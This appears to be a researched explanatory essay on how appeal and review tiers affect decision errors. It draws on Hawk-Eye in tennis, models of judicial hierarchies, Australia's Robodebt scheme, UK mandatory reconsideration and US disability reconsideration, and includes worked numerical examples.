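Without Hawk-Eye review, tennis officials got about 14 per cent of calls within 100 mm of the line wrong. With review, they made slightly fewer mistakes overall. The difference could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign that officials generally became careless because Hawk-Eye would correct them. However, for serves that landed within 20 mm of the line, the rate of wrong calls rose by 7.3 percentage points.

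The clearer change was in the kind of mistake officials made. They seem to have shifted towards mistaken "in" calls, which are less awkward to have reversed because the reversal normally settles who won the point. A mistaken "out" call stops the rally, so after a reversal the umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision too. Officials also reacted during matches: after Hawk-Eye reversed an "out" call, they moved towards calling later close balls in by 11.5 percentage points more than after it upheld one.

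Whether this reaction helped depends on how bad each mistake is. Players challenged only some of the wrong calls, and Hawk-Eye corrected about a third of the mistaken "in" calls and a fifth of the mistaken "out" calls. After corrections, about 9.0 of every 100 close calls were still wrong, compared with 10.2 if officials had kept making the same mistakes as before. But if a mistaken "in" call is more than about four times as harmful as a mistaken "out" call, the officials' reaction made review less valuable than a forecast based on their old mistakes would have suggested.

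The comparison was not randomised, and nearly all the matches without review were played earlier than those with it. When Almog and colleagues looked only at tournaments they had observed both with and without review, the shift between the two kinds of mistake was about 30 per cent smaller and no longer statistically significant. They also cannot separate the effect of possible reversal from that of a public replay in front of a crowd. Two 2026 studies of Major League Baseball that they cite have similar findings. One found that umpires' thresholds can shift during a game when more challenges come from one side, and the other found that umpires adjusted briefly after their calls were overturned.

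### Recognising careful work after a review

An organisation could try to prevent careless first decisions by rewarding careful decision-makers. *Washed Out by the Crowd?* (Ye, 2026) shows in a theoretical model that a good review process can make them harder to identify, because reviewers correct the careless person's mistakes and the final results look similar whoever made the first decision.

Suppose two caseworkers each issue 100 refusals. The careful one gets 10 wrong and the careless one gets 20 wrong. Reviewers detect 80% of the wrong refusals they review and never reverse a correct one.

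| Share of wrongly refused people who appeal | Caseworker | Refusals reversed | Refusals still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Careful | 8 | 2 |
| 1 | Careless | 16 | 4 |
| 0.1 | Careful | 0.8 | 9.2 |
| 0.1 | Careless | 1.6 | 18.4 |

Suppose reviews detect 80 per cent of the errors that are appealed. If everyone appeals, the gap between the caseworkers' final results shrinks from 10 errors to 2, while the gap in their reversals is 8, so reversals distinguish them better. If only one in ten appeals, reversals barely distinguish them, and the final results show most of the difference. Ye finds that reversals become the better measure once reviews correct half of the initial mistakes. At this detection rate, that would require 62.5 per cent of wrongly refused people to appeal.

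Each extra reviewer makes the final report weaker evidence of how carefully the first person worked. In one of Ye's examples, careful work raises the accuracy of the first report from 55 to 65 per cent, and each reviewer sees only the previous conclusion and one new piece of evidence. The 10-point difference shrinks to 5.7 points after one reviewer and 0.7 points after ten. But comparing the first and last reports becomes a better guide to the first person's work, because a first report that still matches the conclusion after many capable reviews was probably right.

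When few people appeal, a benefits office should judge its caseworkers by their final results, but it doesn't know which of its unappealed refusals are wrong unless it audits a random sample. Ye shows that once an organisation knows both the right answer and the first decision, later reviews add nothing to its assessment of the first decision-maker. Counting reversals takes less work than auditing, but it gives caseworkers a reason to favour whoever is most likely to appeal, and organisations can manipulate the counts they publish.

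### Tuning an algorithm to avoid reversals

The theory and field evidence above concern human decision-makers. An algorithm has no reputation to protect, but the people who adjust it may try to reduce the number of refusals that reviewers reverse. Their choices could reproduce the bias in Hübert's model. This is an inference from the model and simple arithmetic, and researchers have not observed it.

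Suppose 500 of the 1,000 wrongful refusals affect a group in which 90 per cent of people appeal, and the other 500 affect a group in which 10 per cent do. The operator has time to fix only one of two faults. Fixing the first would prevent 300 wrongful refusals in the first group, and fixing the second would prevent 300 in the second group.

| What the operator does | Reversals | Wrongful refusals left after appeals |
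|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 400 | 600 |
| Prevents 300 errors in the group that usually appeals | 184 | 516 |
| Prevents 300 errors in the group that seldom appeals | 376 | 324 |

An operator who wants fewer reversals will choose the first fix, even though the second removes more than three times as many lasting errors. Appeals would have corrected most of the errors affecting the first group anyway.

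The operator could even reduce reversals by making the system worse. If a new pair of thresholds prevents 100 wrongful refusals in the first group and adds 300 in the second, reversals fall from 400 to 352, while the errors left after appeals rise from 600 to 848. This can happen without anyone intending it, because an automated search for the settings with the fewest reversals would produce the same result. So might a model that is penalized for each reversal and can use information that predicts who appeals, such as an applicant's language or address.

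Reducing reversals is a reasonable target if every wrongly refused applicant appeals, because reversals then rise and fall with wrongful refusals in both groups. The operator also needs a target for wrongful grants, because otherwise the simplest way to eliminate reversals is to approve every application.

### Retraining on appealed cases

Appeals also produce data that an operator can use to retrain the system. These data could be useful because each reversal identifies a mistake and may come with new evidence. But they cover only people who appealed, much as a lender's repayment data cover only the applicants it accepted.

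Suppose outdated salary records cause 500 wrongful refusals and misread foreign payslips cause another 500. 60 per cent of the people affected by outdated records appeal, compared with 5 per cent of those with foreign payslips. Reviewers detect 80 per cent of the wrongful refusals they see, so they reverse 240 caused by outdated records and 20 caused by misread payslips. Someone looking only at the reversals would think outdated records were 12 times as big a problem, although both faults are equally common.

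If the operator counts every refusal that reviewers did not reverse as correct, the data used to retrain the system include 740 wrongful refusals labelled as correct. Of these, 480 involve foreign payslips, so the system learns to keep refusing applicants who submit them.

Training a system only on appealed cases causes a different problem, because the system could overestimate how often a refusal is a mistake and start granting too many claims. In the earlier example, where 1,000 wrongly refused and 1,000 rightly refused people appealed, half of the appealed refusals were wrong, compared with a tenth of all refusals. The training data would also contain the reviewers' errors.

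These problems can be hard to spot because the usual figures improve. If retraining fixes the outdated records, reversals fall from 260 to 20, but 480 people with foreign payslips still have a wrongful refusal. A random audit of 500 refusals before the retraining would find about 25 errors caused by outdated records and about 25 caused by foreign payslips.

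## When a further review tier removes errors

Even if all 1,000 wrongly refused people in the numerical case appeal, 200 of them lose, because reviewers have a detection rate of 0.8. A second appeal would give those 200 people another chance. Rightly refused people who lost their first appeal could also appeal again, and reviewers would grant some of those appeals by mistake.

### Counting corrections and new errors

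Suppose 100 of the 200 wrongly refused people appeal a second time, along with 900 people who were rightly refused. Reviewers overturn 60 per cent of the wrongful refusals and 5 per cent of the correct ones. They remove 60 errors and create 45, so the total falls by 15. If only 50 wrongly refused people appeal again, alongside the same 900 others, reviewers remove 30 errors but still create 45, so the total rises by 15.

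To put this generally, let *w* be the share of second appeals that come from wrongly refused people, *k* the rate at which the tier corrects wrongful refusals, and *i* the rate at which it reverses correct ones. The tier reduces the number of errors only if

*w* × *k* > (1 − *w*) × *i*

which is the same as

*w* > *i* / (*k* + *i*)

With *k* at 0.6 and *i* at 0.05, the threshold is 7.7 per cent. The share of second appeals that came from wrongly refused people was above this in the first example, at 10 per cent, and below it in the other, at 5.3 per cent. The earlier rule for reviewers who don't know when they are wrong, that *w* must be greater than 1 − *q*, is the special case where *k* equals *q* and *i* equals 1 − *q*.

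Cameron and Kornhauser (2006), in *Appeals Mechanisms, Litigant Selection, and the Structure of Judicial Hierarchies*, similarly ask when another level of appeal is desirable, given how often people appeal wrong decisions and how often the process corrects or introduces errors. In the example, 900 rightly refused people appeal to the further tier, and reviewing their cases introduces 45 errors. At least 75 of the 200 wrongly refused people must also appeal for the tier to correct as many errors as it introduces.

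If reviewers at a further tier have the same skills and evidence as those at the first appeal, they will catch a smaller share of the errors that reach them, because the remaining cases are mostly the harder ones. Suppose 800 of 1,000 wrongful refusals are easy to spot and 200 are hard. Reviewers at the first appeal catch 95 per cent of the easy cases and 20 per cent of the hard ones, so they correct 760 and 40, or 80 per cent overall. That leaves 40 easy cases and 160 hard ones. A second set of reviewers with the same catch rates would correct 38 and 32 of these, or 35 per cent.

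The table shows how much this matters when 100 wrongly and 900 rightly refused people go on.

| Further tier | *k* | *i* | Lowest useful *w* | Change in total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 0.6 | 0.05 | 7.7% | −15 |
| Repeats the first appeal | 0.35 | 0.05 | 12.5% | +10 |
| Reverses more correct refusals | 0.6 | 0.1 | 14.3% | +30 |
| Reverses very few correct refusals | 0.6 | 0.01 | 1.6% | −51 |

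When most second appeals are unfounded, a small change in *i* has a large effect. Reviewers might lower *i* a lot by requiring a document before they reverse a refusal, but they would also turn away some people with good cases and no document.

The count treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If the organisation considers a wrongful refusal twice as bad as a wrongful grant, the threshold in the original example falls to 4 per cent, and the tier is worthwhile even when only 50 wrongly refused people appeal to it. The tier is still expensive, since 1,000 reviews removed a net 15 errors when 100 wrongly refused people appealed.

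### A short look before a full review

Discretionary review, the brief first look described earlier, can save work and raise *w*. *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010) compares it with direct appeal, where every case gets a full hearing.

In his example, a full appeal costs everyone involved a total of $100,000, a preliminary look costs $20,000, and a reversal is worth $250,000 to society. The preliminary look shows whether a case has a 90 or a 10 per cent chance of success, and the court hears only those with a 90 per cent chance. The table gives the average net value of each route.

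| Chance of success before anyone looks | Direct appeal | Preliminary look first |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | −$62,500 | −$12,188 |
| 30% | −$25,000 | $11,250 |
| 50% | $25,000 | $42,500 |
| 80% | $100,000 | $89,375 |

Below about 23 per cent, neither route is worth its cost. Between 23 and 69 per cent, the preliminary look is better because it avoids many expensive hearings that would fail. Above 69 per cent, the preliminary look usually wastes $20,000, because the case will probably go to a full hearing anyway.

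The court cannot apply these thresholds because it knows nothing about a case before reviewing it. Shavell therefore proposes letting appellants choose the route. Someone with a strong case would go straight to a full appeal, while someone who was unsure would pay for a cheaper initial review first. He found no legal system that offers both options. In the United States, where most first appeals are available as of right, about three quarters of all appeals fail, and he thinks many of those appellants would have chosen the cheaper route.

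People's own interests will not always lead them to the best choice for society. If the appellant bears only $40,000 of the $100,000 cost, and a reversal is worth the full $250,000 to her, a direct appeal is worthwhile for her whenever her chance of success is above 16 per cent, but worthwhile for society only above 40 per cent. The proposal also relies on appellants having a reasonable idea of their chances, but participants in the school admissions experiment often appealed when they had none.

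A preliminary look could still help the benefits office, even if nobody gets to choose. Suppose it lets through 80 of the 100 wrongly refused people in the example and 100 of the 900 others. Full reviews with the same *k* and *i* then remove 48 errors and create 5. The net gain rises from 15 to 43, and the office does 180 full reviews instead of 1,000. If only 50 wrongly refused people go on and 40 of them get through, the earlier loss of 15 becomes a gain of 19. The preliminary look has to be much better than chance, because letting through the same fraction of both groups would save work but leave *w* unchanged.

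### How a tier could work without hearing any cases

A further tier can also affect who makes the first appeal. In the 2006 chapter, Cameron and Kornhauser conclude that if the parties appeal exactly the decisions they know to be wrong, the best system for correcting errors has three tiers: a first decision, an appeal and a further appeal.

In a hypothetical case, a customer tells an online marketplace that a parcel worth 1,000 never arrived, and the marketplace refuses a refund. The customer and the retailer both know whether the parcel arrived, but the marketplace does not. Either the customer or the retailer can appeal at a cost of 50, and reviewers at both appeal tiers reverse the previous decision when they are unsure.

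Suppose the parcel did arrive, so the refusal was right. Reviewers at the first appeal have a detection rate of 0.8. If this were the only appeal, the customer would gain 150 on average by appealing, like the rightly refused benefit applicants earlier. With a further tier, the retailer can contest any refund and is certain to win, because the top reviewers will either discover that the parcel arrived or be unsure and reverse the refund. The customer can foresee that she would lose the refund again and be 50 worse off, so she doesn't appeal.

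Now suppose the parcel never arrived. The customer appeals and gets her refund. The retailer could take the case further, but it knows the refund is right and would win only if the top reviewers were unsure. If their detection rate is 0.96, that chance is worth 40, less than the 50 a further appeal would cost, so the retailer accepts the result.

Only wrongly refused customers appeal, reviewers grant every appeal, and the top tier never receives a case. In a marketplace with the same numbers as the benefits office, adding this third tier would reduce the remaining errors from 200 to none, so a fourth would have nothing to correct.

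The accuracy of the first appeal doesn't matter in this model, but the top tier has to meet the earlier condition for separation, which is a detection rate above 1 − *c*/*d*, or 0.95 here. At a detection rate of 0.8, the retailer would gain 150 on average by contesting refunds it knew to be right. Cameron and Kornhauser argue that a top tier with no other cases can meet this standard more easily than a busy one, because its reviewers can give any case that arrives as much time as it needs.

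In *The Judicial Hierarchy*, a review of research on courts, Kastellec (2017) points out that most court systems have three levels and that each level hears fewer cases than the one below, which fits the result. This supports the result only loosely, because supreme courts do hear cases and usually choose which ones. They also make law, which is a reason to have a top court even if the courts below make no mistakes.

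### When nobody contests a mistaken reversal

The customer with an unfounded claim didn't pursue it because the retailer knew it was unfounded and could appeal. A benefit applicant has no such opponent. The office has only the register, so it doesn't know whether she is working, and it may have no way to appeal against its own reviewers.

In *Decision Rules in a Judicial Hierarchy*, Cameron and Kornhauser show how much the opponent's knowledge matters. Let *t* be the probability that the opponent knows the truth and so contests a mistaken reversal. A rightly refused person keeps the money only if the reviewer at the first appeal is unsure and nobody contests the reversal. She stays away if

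(1 − *q*) × (1 − *t*) × *d* < *c*

If *q* is 0.8, *d* is 1,000 and *c* is 50, *t* must be above 0.75. If a chatbot reduces *c*, the cost of appealing, to 5, *t* must be above 0.975. If *t* is zero, the condition is the same as without a further tier.

The last case applies to the benefits office. If its reviewers reverse refusals when they are unsure, they create 1,800 wrongful grants, as before. Nobody appeals those grants to the top tier, so even perfectly accurate reviewers there would not correct them.

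If the office had the right to contest reversals, it could contest every one that rested on doubt. This would deter unfounded appeals at first. But once only wrongly refused people appealed, the office would be paying to contest reversals that were all correct. It would have a reason to stop, and unfounded appeals would return.

Cameron and Kornhauser find a design that avoids this problem and relies only on what the applicant knows. When reviewers are unsure, those at the first appeal uphold the refusal and those at the top tier reverse it. The top tier must have a detection rate above 0.95. All 1,000 wrongly refused people appeal; 800 win at the first appeal and the other 200 win at the top tier. A rightly refused person would lose the first appeal. If the first reviewer was unsure, the applicant could try the top tier, but with a detection rate of 0.96 that appeal is worth only 40 and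 costs 50. Rightly refused people therefore have no reason to appeal, and no errors remain.

Cameron and Kornhauser describe three arrangements that remove every error when the opponent may not know the truth. They think this one works in the widest range of circumstances. It also gives the organisation a reason to improve the first appeal, because raising its detection rate from 0.8 to 0.9 would halve the number of people who need a second.

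However, the design depends on 200 people appealing twice. If half of them give up, 100 errors remain. The first reviewers must also be willing to uphold refusals that their colleagues will later reverse, which reviewers who dislike being reversed would avoid. And the top reviewers need to be much better than those below them, perhaps because they can demand records or interview the applicant. With the same skills and evidence, they could not reach 0.95 on the hardest cases.

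### Robodebt's unused second tier

An organisation that can appeal may decide not to, as Australia's government did during the Robodebt scheme. From 2015, the scheme compared welfare recipients' reported earnings with annual income data from the tax office. It divided the annual figure evenly between fortnights and treated any gap as a sign of overpayment. A student who earned 13,000 Australian dollars in six months of work, then claimed benefits for six months with no earnings, could appear to have earned 500 dollars in every fortnight of the year. If she could not explain the difference, the system issued a debt. The scheme wrongly recovered more than 750 million Australian dollars from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

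Recipients could take their case to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body with two tiers. At the first tier, hearings were private, only the recipient attended, and the tribunal did not publish its decisions. Either side could then appeal to the second tier, where both had to appear and the tribunal usually published its decisions.

The first tier worked fairly well for those who reached it. Between 2016 and 2022, it made 431 decisions questioning the legal basis for averaging income and about 114 accepting averaging in the circumstances, according to Royal Commission findings cited in Kyrou (2024), *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*. The Royal Commission was a public inquiry that reported on the scheme in 2023. The minister quoted in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* puts the first figure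 at 424, citing the same inquiry. Together, Kyrou's two figures come to about one decision for every 700 people from whom the scheme wrongly recovered money.

In March 2017, Terry Carney, a longstanding tribunal member, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. Before ruling, he had put questions of law to the department and invited it to the hearing. It did not attend. Its written reply left two of his questions unanswered and did not consider whether averaging was lawful. After the ruling, the department's lawyers found no grounds to challenge it. The department never appealed any of its first-tier defeats to the second tier, and it did not mention Carney's ruling to the tribunal in later cases.

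Cameron and Kornhauser's model predicts this in one sense. The department had rightly lost, so it did not appeal, and the recipients who won had no reason to, so the top tier had no cases to hear. But the model deals with one case at a time and assumes that a correct result settles the matter, whereas the department accepted each defeat and kept using the same method against everyone else. An empty top tier can therefore mean that the tiers below have settled every case correctly, or that an organisation is keeping a question from reaching it.

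There is good evidence that the department wanted to avoid a public ruling. Kyrou quotes a May 2018 recommendation against challenging one decision because a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and could undermine the whole scheme. According to The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023), Carney told the inquiry that the department normally appealed quickly when a ruling threatened a major policy. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the Royal Commission found the lack of appeals had shielded the government from bad publicity.

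An organisation might choose not to appeal even if it expected to win. Suppose it has a 90 per cent chance of overturning a ruling against a debt of 1,000, but a public defeat would force it to cancel 10,000 similar debts. By appealing, it would gain an average of 900 from the single case but lose an average of a million on the others.

Poor internal communication also played a part. The manager of the department's appeals branch told the inquiry that she had not read the key ruling, and that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person. The inquiry found that nobody had told the head of the department about the adverse decisions.

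The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that the agencies identify significant first-tier rulings and bring them to senior officials' attention. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish such rulings. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* urges all agencies whose decisions the tribunal can review to learn systematically from its decisions.

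### Rulings that help people who did not appeal

A further tier that publishes its rulings can correct errors in cases it never hears. The tier in the earlier example saw 50 wrongly refused people and added a net 15 errors. If one of its 30 corrections exposed a fault that had affected 100 other people, and the office then reopened and corrected their cases, the tier would instead remove a net 85 errors. A mistaken ruling can also carry its error into other cases, so cases that will guide others deserve more time and more senior reviewers.

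Published rulings also make decisions more consistent. During Robodebt, a recipient's success depended partly on which tribunal member heard the case. The department justified continuing on the grounds that not every member had rejected averaging. A published ruling from the second tier would have made that argument much harder to defend.

Individuals have little reason to seek such rulings. The applicant who lost a supplement of 60 would still not appeal, even if her case could restore the same amount to 1,000 other people. Shavell similarly argues that when a supreme court settles a conflict between lower courts, the ruling may be valuable to society but worth nothing extra to the person appealing. This is one of his reasons for letting supreme courts continue to choose their cases, although he favours giving people a choice of routes at the first level of appeal.

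Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the old tribunal in October 2024, can examine an important issue without waiting for someone to lose and appeal. Kyrou, who later became its president, described the design while the bill was still before Parliament. The president can send a case that raises such an issue straight to a Guidance and Appeals Panel, and a party can ask for a referral after a first ruling. The panel has two or three members, at least one of them very senior, and considers the facts afresh. Other members must normally take its guidance decisions into account in similar cases. The tribunal must publish rulings with significant legal or policy consequences, and it can compel an agency to attend.

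Kyrou believes that, with these powers, the tribunal would have acted on Robodebt by March 2017 at the latest, though he said this before the tribunal had opened. He acknowledges that the department could have avoided a panel ruling by offering to settle the case. A settlement would have helped one recipient and left the averaging method in place, although the tribunal could still have reported the problem to ministers.

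Meta's Oversight Board, an external body that the company set up to review its decisions about posts, chooses a small number of cases and publishes its reasons. Meta must follow the Board's ruling on a post but not its wider policy recommendations. The Board can correct few errors directly, so its value depends mostly on whether Meta applies its reasoning to similar posts and changes its rules.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users can instead take individual disputes to certified out-of-court bodies. These bodies are closer to an ordinary further tier, except that platforms do not have to follow their decisions. Suppose such a body hears the original 1,000 cases and the platform carries out half of its reversals, whether they are right or wrong. Both *k* and *i* are then halved, to 0.3 and 0.025. The threshold for *w* is still 7.7 per cent, but the net gain falls from 15 errors to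 7.5. If the platform mostly rejects the reversals that would require it to change its system, the loss is greater, because those rulings could have helped people who never appealed.

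## When a further review tier discourages people from contesting

Some organisations make people go through an internal review before they can appeal to anyone independent. People who win the internal review avoid a longer dispute, but everyone else has to appeal twice, and that prospect may deter some of them from appealing at all. People don't have to do anything when an organisation routinely checks decisions before sending them out, but such a check could also make them less likely to appeal.

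### Paying for two appeals

Suppose a benefits office wrongly refuses a woman a payment of 140. She has a 60 per cent chance of winning before an independent tribunal, and an appeal costs her 50. If she can go straight to the tribunal, her appeal is worth

0.6 × 140 − 50 = 34

The office then makes her request an internal review first. This also costs her 50, and she has a 10 per cent chance of winning it. If she loses, she can go on to the tribunal, so contesting the refusal is now worth

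0.1 × 140 − 50 + 0.9 × 34 = −5.4

She therefore accepts the refusal, although the two stages together would have given her a 64 per cent chance of winning. The table shows how the result changes with the stake.

| Stake | Value of a direct appeal | Value with the internal review first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | −31 |
| 140 | 34 | −5.4 |
| 300 | 130 | 97 |
| 1,000 | 550 | 545 |
| 2,000 | 1,150 | 1,185 |

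The internal review deters people with between about 83 and 148 at stake. The review hardly matters with 1,000 at stake, and above 1,125 the better chance of winning outweighs the extra cost.

Small changes to the process would make contesting worthwhile for the woman. If she had a 16 per cent chance of succeeding at the internal review, contesting would be worth about 1. If the office forwarded every failed review to the tribunal at no further cost to her, contesting would be worth 39.6, which is more than a direct appeal.

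On these figures, a person who loses the internal review should still go on to the tribunal, because she has already spent the first 50 and going on is worth 34. But losing may change her view of her chances, and she will stop if she now thinks her chance at the tribunal is less than 36 per cent.

Many errors can remain when people give up after an internal review, even when the stakes are high. Suppose 1,000 people are wrongly refused, and a tribunal would correct 600 of the refusals if they all appealed directly. If they all request an internal review first, it corrects 100. If the other 900 then go on to the tribunal, it corrects 540 more, for a total of 640. If only half of them go on, the total is 370. At these success rates, the internal review increases the number of corrections only if at least 93 per cent of the people who lose it go on to the tribunal. If the review corrected 40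 per cent of the refusals, 56 per cent would be enough.

### Mandatory reconsideration in the UK

Since October 2013, people in Great Britain who dispute a benefit decision by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) have had to ask it for a *mandatory reconsideration* before they can appeal to an independent tribunal. DWP's *Mandatory Reconsiderations, requests and decisions to October 2014, Great Britain* lists the aims of this step as resolving disputes early and reducing unnecessary demand on the tribunal.

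Appeals to the tribunal then fell from 507,131 in 2012–13 to 108,335 in 2014–15, according to Benefits and Work's *80% fall in social security appeals*, published on an advice website for claimants. In DWP's *Minister welcomes sharp fall in appeals against benefit decisions*, a press release from June 2014, the minister welcomed the early part of this fall and credited the new process with sparing claimants the stress of a tribunal. But appeals could also have fallen because DWP refused fewer people, or because more people gave up.

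Benefits and Work's *Dramatic fall in ESA appeals* reports evidence that Judge Robert Martin, the tribunal's president, gave to a parliamentary committee about Employment and Support Allowance (ESA), a benefit for people whose illness limits their ability to work. The tribunal had received around 37,000 appeals over fitness-for-work assessments in March 2013, but he estimated fewer than 1,000 a year later. He suggested that there was less to appeal against because the contractor was assessing fewer people and there were delays in the process.

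The most thorough review of the reform is the Social Security Advisory Committee's *Decision Making and Mandatory Reconsideration* (2016). It confirms that ESA appeals were already falling before October 2013. But appeals over Housing Benefit and council tax support, which did not require a reconsideration, did not fall in the same way. The committee concluded that there would probably have been more ESA appeals without the reform. Tax credits fit this explanation less well. HMRC, the tax authority, introduced the same requirement for them in April 2014, and appeals rose at first, then fell but stayed above their 2012–13 level.

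Early correction can explain only a small part of the fall in ESA appeals. The committee's figures show that officials had reconsidered about 296,000 ESA decisions by April 2016, or roughly 10,000 a month. Even if they had reversed every one, there would have been far fewer reversals a month than the 37,000 appeals Martin reported for March 2013, though that month may have been unusually busy. Requests for reconsideration did not replace most of the missing appeals, so either DWP had refused fewer people or fewer of those it refused had disputed the decision.

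The officials also reversed few of the decisions they did reconsider, changing about 10 per cent of those that had found someone fit for work. The tribunal overturned 58 per cent of the ESA decisions it heard in 2015–16. These rates are close to those in the calculation above, but they include people whom DWP had rightly refused, so they don't measure a wrongly refused person's chance of success at each stage.

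The tribunal's overturn rate for ESA had been 45 per cent in late 2013, according to Benefits and Work's *Latest tribunal service statistics published*. If reconsideration had mainly resolved the strongest cases, the rate should have fallen afterwards. It rose instead, which suggests that people with weaker cases were more likely to drop out, or that DWP's decisions had become worse. The increase does not show how many people with strong cases also dropped out.

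### Who gave up, and why

More direct evidence comes from Personal Independence Payment (PIP), which helps with the extra costs of disability. Between April 2013 and September 2020, the Department for Work and Pensions left 780,000 PIP awards unchanged after reconsideration. Only 46 per cent of these claimants appealed, although 67 per cent of the appeals that reached a hearing succeeded, according to *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, a report by the UK law reform charity JUSTICE.

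The 420,000 people who stopped there probably had weaker cases on average than those who went on. Some may have found DWP's explanation convincing. But if even one in five would have won, 84,000 people missed out on money they were entitled to.

This pattern has continued. DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) follows 3.6 million first decisions made between 2021 and 2025. Claimants asked DWP to reconsider 20 per cent of them, and it changed the award in 16 per cent of the reconsiderations it completed. Claimants appealed after 34 per cent of completed reconsiderations, and the tribunal overturned 65 per cent of the decisions that reached a hearing.

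Claimants have several reasons to stop contesting a decision. JUSTICE points out that those who appeal have to explain their case and provide their evidence a second time. The Social Security Advisory Committee heard from advisers and tribunal judges that some claimants thought the reconsideration was their appeal, because the letter mentioned the right to go further only at the end. Others said helpline staff had told them not to bother without new medical evidence, although the rules did not require any.

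The reform also made contesting a decision more expensive for ESA claimants. Previously, someone found fit for work could receive a basic rate of ESA as soon as they appealed. After the reform, payments resumed only once DWP had finished the reconsideration and the claimant had appealed. Meanwhile, DWP advised people to claim Jobseeker's Allowance, which meant declaring that they were fit and available for work. Some claimants feared that this would damage their case, and jobcentres turned others away as too ill. People without an income also had a reason to request the reconsideration immediately, before they had gathered their evidence.

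Low expectations of a review can become self-fulfilling. An advice service in Salford told the committee that many representatives held evidence back for the tribunal because they thought DWP would ignore it. Officials then had less evidence and were more likely to uphold the refusal, which gave representatives less reason to send evidence next time.

The committee's figures on benefit sanctions offer weak evidence that people are more likely to contest a decision when they have a better chance of getting it changed. In the third quarter of 2014, claimants disputed 12 per cent of decisions to cut their Jobseeker's Allowance, and DWP changed 31 per cent of the disputed decisions. By the end of 2015, both shares had fallen, to 5 per cent and 12 per cent. But in early 2014, claimants disputed only 6 per cent of decisions, even though DWP changed 30 per cent of those.

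In DWP's *PIP Mandatory Reconsiderations* (2026), researchers interviewed 37 claimants, 20 of whom had not requested a reconsideration. Some of the 20 were satisfied with their award, while others were exhausted by the application or thought nothing would change. One expected challenging the decision to be harder than applying. The interviews help explain why people do not request a reconsideration, but the sample is too small to show how common each reason is.

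An internal review may also suit an organisation that gains from refusals. From November 2014, HMRC paid a contractor, Concentrix, by results to check tax credit awards, and let it reconsider its own decisions. The committee noted that this could give Concentrix's staff a reason not to change them. Concentrix lost its payment if the tribunal overturned a decision, but that could happen only if the claimant went on to appeal after the review.

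### Reconsideration in US Social Security

A person who is denied US disability benefits normally asks the state agency for an internal review, called *reconsideration*, and can then request a hearing before an administrative law judge. In 1999, the Social Security Administration dropped reconsideration in ten states, including part of California, and planned to spend the savings on better first decisions. It restored the stage between January 2019 and March 2020.

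The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration’s Reconsideration Level of Appeal* (2020) reports that in 2015, in states that had kept reconsideration, examiners granted benefits to 84,866 people at that stage and refused 616,917, a success rate of 12 per cent. In a sample of 100 of these refusals, 14 people took no further action, so the true share could plausibly be between about 8 and 22 per cent. The others appealed or made a new claim, and the inspector general estimated that 55 per cent of them eventually received benefits.

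Far fewer people gave up in the US than after a PIP reconsideration. One possible reason is that more is at stake, since the calculation shows that an internal review deters people less when the stakes are higher. US disability benefits go to people who cannot do substantial work, whereas PIP covers extra costs and people can receive it while working. But the two figures are not directly comparable, because the US figure also counts anyone who made a new claim as having continued.

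The best test would be whether a larger share of refused claimants reached a judge in the ten states without reconsideration. The inspector general compared waiting times between the two groups of states, but not how many people gave up. The Social Security Advisory Board (2020), an independent federal body, tried to evaluate reconsideration but found that data were missing or that SSA had decided not to share them. Even a full comparison would have been hard to interpret, because SSA had also tested other changes as possible replacements for reconsideration, such as letting examiners decide some claims without a doctor's signature.

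The RECON Act, a bill introduced in April 2026, would make reconsideration optional. It was still with a House committee in mid-June, according to *New Bill Would Make Reconsideration Optional* by the Empire Justice Center, a New York advocacy group. An optional review avoids the problem in the calculation because the woman with 140 at stake could go straight to the tribunal. Someone with a new document that settles the case could still choose the internal review.

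### What internal reviews do well

Internal reviews are usually much faster than hearings. In April 2026, half of PIP reconsiderations on new claims took 43 days or less. Appeals took an average of 33 weeks to reach a hearing, according to Benefits and Work's *More PIP appeals fail as waiting list quadruples in 4 years*.

People who lose the internal review wait longer overall, so the review's effect on total waiting time depends on how many win. In the United States, people who won at reconsideration in 2015 had waited an average of 310 days since applying. People who won at a hearing in 2018 had waited 845 days in states without reconsideration and 924 days in states with it. Reconsideration therefore saved each of its 84,866 winners about 535 days, or 45 million days in total. It added about 79 days to the wait of each of the roughly 290,000 people who won later, or 23 million days in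 total. This estimate is rough because it combines different years and some of the later winners had made new claims.

The balance has probably changed since then. The Empire Justice Center reports that the average reconsideration took 108.5 days in the 2019 financial year and 213.1 days in 2023. It also cites the bill's supporters' estimate that reconsideration now adds eight months to an appeal. If each of the 290,000 people who won later waited an extra eight months, their added waiting time would total about 70 million days.

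Internal reviews are also cheaper to run than hearings. SSA said that reconsideration approves some claims earlier and at a lower administrative cost, according to the Standard Democrat (2020), a Missouri newspaper. SSA also estimated that restoring the stage would save $3.9 billion in programme spending over ten years. If that figure includes benefits that people would no longer receive, some of the saving could come from people who were entitled to benefits but gave up contesting the decision.

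An internal review can correct many errors even with a low success rate. For PIP, 16 per cent of the 710,000 reconsiderations requested between 2021 and 2025 would be about 114,000 changed awards. The tribunal overturned 3 per cent of the 3.6 million first decisions, or about 108,000. The two stages therefore changed similar numbers of awards, although many people who won a reconsideration might also have won at the tribunal.

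A cheap internal review can also attract people who would never have gone to a tribunal. The applicant who lost a supplement of 60 would not pay 50 for a 60 per cent chance of getting it back. But she would make a phone call that cost her 3 for a 10 per cent chance, because that chance would be worth 6 to her. Of the reconsiderations requested in the first year for which DWP recorded the method, 65 per cent came by telephone.

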